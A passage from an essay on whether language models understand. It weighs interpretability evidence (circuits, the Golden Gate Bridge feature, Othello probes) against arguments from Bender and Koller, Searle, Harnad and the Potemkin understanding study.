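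Nanda's team repeated some of the tests on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The multilingual tests worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because the model is weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris had overlapping directions, so swapping France could partly swap Paris too. Gurnee and colleagues had tested for this in Claude and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against a simple overlap. The evidence is therefore stronger for Claude than for Qwen, and it isn't yet clear how many models work this way.

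### Whether models have modules

In the human theory, the workspace connects modules, parts of the brain that each do one kind of work largely on their own. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of such clearly separate modules outside the J-space. But *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models do have this kind of human-like organisation.

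To test whether a model has separate modules for arithmetic and for reasoning about people's beliefs, researchers need to disable each in turn. Disabling the arithmetic module should harm performance on arithmetic but not on belief questions, and disabling the belief module should do the reverse. In Li and Subramani's tests, disabling groups of neurons came much closer to producing this pattern than disabling whole attention heads and MLPs did.

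Specialised neurons would still not be modules in the theory's sense, because a module does much of its work before it shares the result, while two groups of neurons could serve different tasks and yet exchange information at every layer. Butlin and colleagues think a model may consist of many circuits that vary widely in how sophisticated and how connected they are. They add that even the human brain may not divide neatly into modules.

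## Whether these mechanisms amount to understanding

People debating whether language models understand rarely require them to add the way people do. By that standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths to 95 would show that it doesn't understand addition. Those who deny that models understand mostly argue that no internal mechanism would be enough, either because text leaves out what words are about or because running a program isn't understanding. Those who think models do understand first have to say what understanding is, and then match mechanisms to it.

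### An octopus, a room and a dictionary

In their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it notices which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. Its answers sound right, although it has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut. Bender and Koller expected it to fail when the islander needed something new, such as instructions for a coconut catapult or help fending off a bear.

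Contrary to the prediction about catapults, current models often give plausible answers to such questions, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. In their retelling of the story, the islanders may never notice the switch. But the main premise of Bender and Koller's argument doesn't depend on that prediction. They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate. Training on text supplies only the forms, so in their view a model has nothing from which to learn the relation. A general circuit doesn't refute that premise, because the octopus could have a perfect procedure for adding any numbers in the messages and still know nothing of what the islanders intend.

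Bender and Koller also made a claim about mechanism, which Yetman (2025) picks out in *Representation in large language models*. They held that a model could respond coherently to unfamiliar messages only if it could "memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". The copying circuit is a counterexample for one narrow task, because it continues strings nobody has written before without storing any of them.

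In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to put together answers so good that they take him for a Chinese speaker, though he understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. His argument doesn't depend on what the training data leaves out, and a general algorithm inside a model can't count against it, because the rule book could contain that same algorithm.

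Yetman describes the man in Searle's Chinese room as using a look-up table. Circuits are evidence against that picture of language models, but Searle's conclusion covers every program. His critics have usually objected that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Neither argument depends on what the rules are.

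In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean something to the system itself, and not just to the people who read its output. He called this the symbol grounding problem. In his example, a system that knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, so every definition leads only to more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière restate the problem for language models, which compute with vectors. These vectors are less arbitrary than dictionary symbols, since words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, but this similarity still relates words only to other words.

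Harnad's argument depends on the premise that meaning requires a link to the world that doesn't rely on a human interpreter. A circuit for adding or copying doesn't supply this link by itself. But evidence about models could be relevant, because what an internal state is linked to may depend on what activates it, what it causes and why training produced it.

### What Bender asks for

In March 2025, Bender debated the question with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she said that the claim that language models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that data that would help verify it must not be hidden. In her view, putting text in and getting text out tests only how closely a system models its training data. Bubeck agreed that benchmarks don't show understanding, but thought people could judge it by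 talking to a system and seeing how deep it can go.

The museum's summary mentions no exchange about interpretability. Bender's complaint about text in and text out doesn't apply to ablation or patching, which change the inside of a model to see what causes its answers, but her demand for open data is relevant to interpretability research. Anyone can search the training text of the Pythia models to see whether it contains a sentence. Outsiders can't do this for Claude, so they have to rely on invented inputs or trust what Anthropic reports.

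Bender also argued that a chatbot makes sense only because its readers make sense of it, and finding a circuit would not change her mind about that. She described understanding between people as involving much more than words, including context and cues from the speaker. By that definition, the claim that a language model understands is more extraordinary, and there is good reason to start from doubt. Someone who uses a less demanding definition needs less evidence to support the claim.

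### Understanding as seeing connections

Beckmann and Queloz do mean something less demanding. They start from a tradition in philosophy which holds that to understand something is to grasp how its parts hang together, or, in Wittgenstein's phrase, to see connections. They then distinguish three kinds of understanding and tie each to a kind of mechanism:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. The mechanism is a feature that responds to all of them.
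- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. An MLP can do this by adding "physicist" to the residual stream when the feature for Curie is active. Some facts also change as the model reads, like the board inside the Othello network.
- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through one rule. The main example is the network that replaced its memorised sums with a rule for adding angles.

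Beckmann and Queloz don't count the copying circuit as principled understanding because, although it works on any tokens, it doesn't connect any facts. But they argue that the circuit for adding angles meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because it relies on facts of geometry, applies one principle to thousands of sums and correctly solves sums that weren't in the training data.

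A pocket calculator also covers all its sums with one compact procedure, which is a problem for the view that such a procedure amounts to understanding. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network found its rule from examples, while the calculator's rule came from engineers. But then understanding depends on a mechanism's history as well as on what it does. They could also say that a calculator has no concept of number, but the small network doesn't seem to have a richer one, since it has only 113 number symbols and uses them only for addition.

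Which Othello network seems to understand the game better depends on the test. In the network trained on championship games, squares far from the predicted move influenced the prediction. In the one trained on random games, only the squares that made the move legal had much influence. Beckmann and Queloz take the influence of distant squares as a hallmark of understanding, since expert players also consider the whole board. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones, the championship network soon made illegal moves, while the other still made almost none.

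Beckmann and Queloz distinguish "crystallised" understanding, which training fixes in place, from "fluid" understanding, the ability to find a new principle while working on a new problem. Their evidence from circuits supports only the first kind, and they accept that Chollet and other critics have found real limits in models' fluid understanding.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of a concept is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 with a sparse autoencoder. By their account, the researchers tested three things.

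The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to pictures of the bridge, mentions of it in several languages, and descriptions that don't name it, such as "the colored bridge in SF".

The feature that responds to the bridge was most active only when the bridge itself was present, which suggests that it stands for that bridge rather than for bridges in general or famous landmarks. Weaker activity for similar bridges or other sights in San Francisco is compatible with this.

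Amplifying the feature made the model keep returning to the bridge in conversations on any subject. At ten times the feature's usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz say the model learns a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge because it helps predict text. Text about this bridge continues differently from text about the Brooklyn Bridge, whatever words or language the writer uses, so a model that can tell the two apart makes fewer errors. The same reasoning would explain another feature they mention, which is active for descriptions of eyes in several languages, for the colon in ":)" and for code that draws eyes on a screen.

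Together, the activation and specificity results are good evidence that the model groups very different inputs in one category. The amplification result is weaker than it looks, because the feature never reaches ten times its normal maximum in ordinary use. The experiment shows how the direction can affect the output, but not how much the model relies on it when someone asks about bridges. Korznikov and colleagues also found that autoencoders with partly random features worked about as well as normal ones for editing specific facts. A more informative experiment would switch the feature off in ordinary text, then check whether the model could still name the bridge from a description and whether it could still name others.

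### From correlation to representation

Even a very specific feature might only correlate with the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz accept that any model that predicts text well will form internal states that correlate with whatever shaped the text, and that a state needs more than this correlation to be about the bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz discuss a related doubt about the Othello network, from which researchers could at first read the board only with complex probes. A sceptic might compare the network to a climate model that has no variable for jet streams. Someone who knows about jet streams could build a classifier to find them in the model's activity, but that wouldn't show that the model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz answer that simple probes could later read the board too, and that editing the network's representation of the board changed its moves.

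Yetman proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state R to represent something, z. R carries information about z, the system can use that information, its use makes possible robust behaviour that relates to z, and R plays a causal part in that behaviour. He measures the information as

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

where H(z) is the uncertainty about z, and H(z | R) is what remains once R is known. If half of a set of texts are about the bridge, the uncertainty about whether a given text is one of them is 1 bit. A feature that is active in exactly those texts removes all of it, so it carries 1 bit, and an unrelated feature carries none.

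The other conditions exclude states that correlate with something by accident, or that have the wrong kind of effect. You can use a map of Toronto to find your way or to soak up spilled milk, but only the first use depends on its information about the streets. Similarly, if ablating a feature damages a model's performance, that doesn't prove the feature represents anything. The effect has to fit the feature's supposed content, as when Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California features inside Claude and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

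Yetman uses these conditions to argue against the view that models only look things up. In one of his examples, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a GPT model sixty colour codes with their names and asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they shuffled the pairs at random. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had an unfamiliar name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model did just as well, at 36%. It can't have memorised those pairs, though its many errors suggest it captured the relations only loosely.

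Some sceptics answer that models look things up approximately. A translation program that has never seen "kitty" might group it with "kitten", because the words share several letter pairs, and so translate it as *chaton*. Yetman replies that such a program compares the word with stored representations of letter pairs. The reply is fair, but a sceptic can accept it in full, because letter pairs are features of text. Yetman takes no position on whether models represent the world or only text.

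Researchers have found that some text-trained models arrange colour words roughly as people perceive the colours, with similar colours close together. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) warns that such matches are easy to come by. The distances between states in a frog's brain might, by pure chance, match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The colour match may also have a less far-fetched explanation. The ways people use "turquoise" and "navy" already reflect what the colours look like, so a model might rely only on those patterns of use, and the match with the colours themselves would be a side effect.

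Williams therefore makes two demands. The model's processing must respond to the internal relations, and the model's success must depend on how well those relations match the thing in the world. Models seem able to meet the first demand. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in which a vector taken from the step between "Poland" and "Warsaw" also turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. The sceptic can accept that the model uses this relation but still argue that it is a relation between words, so the second demand is not met.

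### Whether a feature can be wrong

Harding (2023), whose account Yetman discusses, holds that a state represents something only if it could also misrepresent it, as a map can show a street that doesn't exist. Yetman drops this condition. He thinks accuracy alone doesn't explain success, since a driver who uses only the highways does equally well with a perfect map and with one that is wrong about everything else.

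Those who keep the condition need to explain what makes a feature's activity a mistake. When Claude called itself a bridge after its bridge feature was amplified, people could see that it was wrong. But if their judgement is the only standard, the meaning still comes from them, as Harnad's argument implies. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the standard in the model's training instead.

The idea comes from biology, and Williams illustrates it with a frog that snaps at small black flying things. Frogs have kept this habit because those things have usually been flies, which frogs eat. A frog that snaps up a flying pellet has therefore made a mistake, even if the pellet is small and black. Training also keeps internal states because of what they achieve, so a feature's content would depend on what training rewarded.

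Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland but right about what people write. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text, so it would reward a false continuation if that was how the text continued. A sceptic can therefore argue that the features learned in pretraining are about text rather than the world.

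Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two solutions. The first is the later training that makes a model into a chatbot. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns their preferences, and developers use its scores to adjust the model. Since people prefer true answers, at least when they can recognise them, the state of the world now affects which features the training keeps. A sceptic will object that this rewards what people believe, so if they all still think that the capital is Warsaw, the training rewards "Warsaw" too. But a pupil with an out-of-date teacher has a false belief about Poland, not a true one about the teacher, so learning from fallible people can't be enough to rule out content about the world.

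The second reply is that some text is hard to predict without tracking what it is about. The moves in a game depend on the board, and the answer to a sum depends on the numbers. If nobody has ever written down a particular sum, there are no statistics about how it usually continues, so a circuit that gets it right must be doing arithmetic. This reply is strong for sums and Othello, where a lack of contact with the world matters least, and the best evidence for it comes from such subjects. It is much weaker for coconuts, whose colour, taste and weight no rule could derive from text.

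Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that any of this amounts to understanding. They think a link to the world may be a crucial step towards it but is unlikely to be enough. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) considers what such a link would still contribute. It would at least remove Harnad's reason for denying that models understand, though not Searle's.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

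*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) raises an objection that needs no theory of meaning. The study tested seven models, including GPT-4o from 2024, on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often went wrong when they had to recognise examples, produce them or edit them. A model might, for instance, explain the form of a haiku and then write one with six syllables in the first line. The study measures this as

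potemkin rate = wrong answers about a concept / all answers about it, counting only concepts the model defined correctly

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports that all the models it tested often failed to apply concepts they had defined correctly, in every subject area. Asking for a definition is useful in an exam because a person who can give it can usually apply it as well. If models can define a concept without being able to apply it, their exam results are much weaker evidence of what they understand.

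People also recite definitions they can't apply, so the objection depends on how much more often models do it. Part of the study sets a demanding standard, counting a concept as understood only if the model answers ten further questions about its use. If this means all ten, a model that gets 90% of such questions right would pass only about 35% of the time. The rates may also have changed, since the models tested are now several generations old.

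Evidence about mechanisms suggests another reply. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1 in a sum that it had worked out differently, apparently because it learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. Models could also learn to define a concept separately from learning to apply it. Beckmann and Queloz also mention studies of logical arguments, in which a model had a circuit that handled logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to content often overrode it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument if the argument contained absurd statements such as "All vegetations are institutions".

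So a model may fail to apply a concept even though it has a mechanism that could apply it. Researchers could test this by checking whether the features that are active when a model defines a concept correctly are also active when it misapplies the concept. De Varda and colleagues did something similar for sums written in words, and found that models mostly failed when they hardly used the neurons they used for sums written in digits. Such a result would explain the failures, but they would still count against the model's understanding. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely on shortcuts too, but think people can notice these shortcuts and override them in favour of a few principles. They see little sign of such control in language models.

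### Which disputes evidence can settle

Beckmann and Queloz would ask which kinds of understanding models have, rather than whether they understand. Their first kind draws on Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who in 2023 called concepts "the fundamental units of understanding in human cognition". But Beckmann and Queloz also think people need ideas of understanding less closely modelled on human understanding. A network could then understand modular addition in one sense and nothing in another. Bubeck similarly called understanding a continuum in the debate with Bender.

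Allowing several kinds makes the debate more precise, but it doesn't refute Bender. If one kind consists in working out what another person intends, a circuit for addition is no evidence of it. Several of the disputes combine a question that experiments can answer with a decision about what to count:

| Dispute | What experiments can show | What depends on the word |
|---|---|---|
| The octopus | Whether a model gives good answers about new situations | Whether meaning requires a speaker's intentions |
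| The Chinese Room | Which program a model runs | Whether running any program could be enough |
| The Golden Gate Bridge feature | What activates it and what the model uses it for | Whether such a feature is a concept |
| Grounding | Which answers training rewarded, and which features it produced | Whether a link through other people's text is close enough |
| Misapplied definitions | How often models fail, and which mechanism is responsible | How reliable a concept's use must be before it counts as understood |

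The two sides use the word "understanding" differently, but they are closer on how far to trust models in practice. TIME quotes Bender on the "danger inherent in people thinking it understands", and her example is the islander facing a bear. Beckmann and Queloz do attribute understanding to models, but they warn that even broad success can't show whether a model relies on a principle or on many shortcuts. On either view, the islander would have reason to be careful with the octopus's advice.
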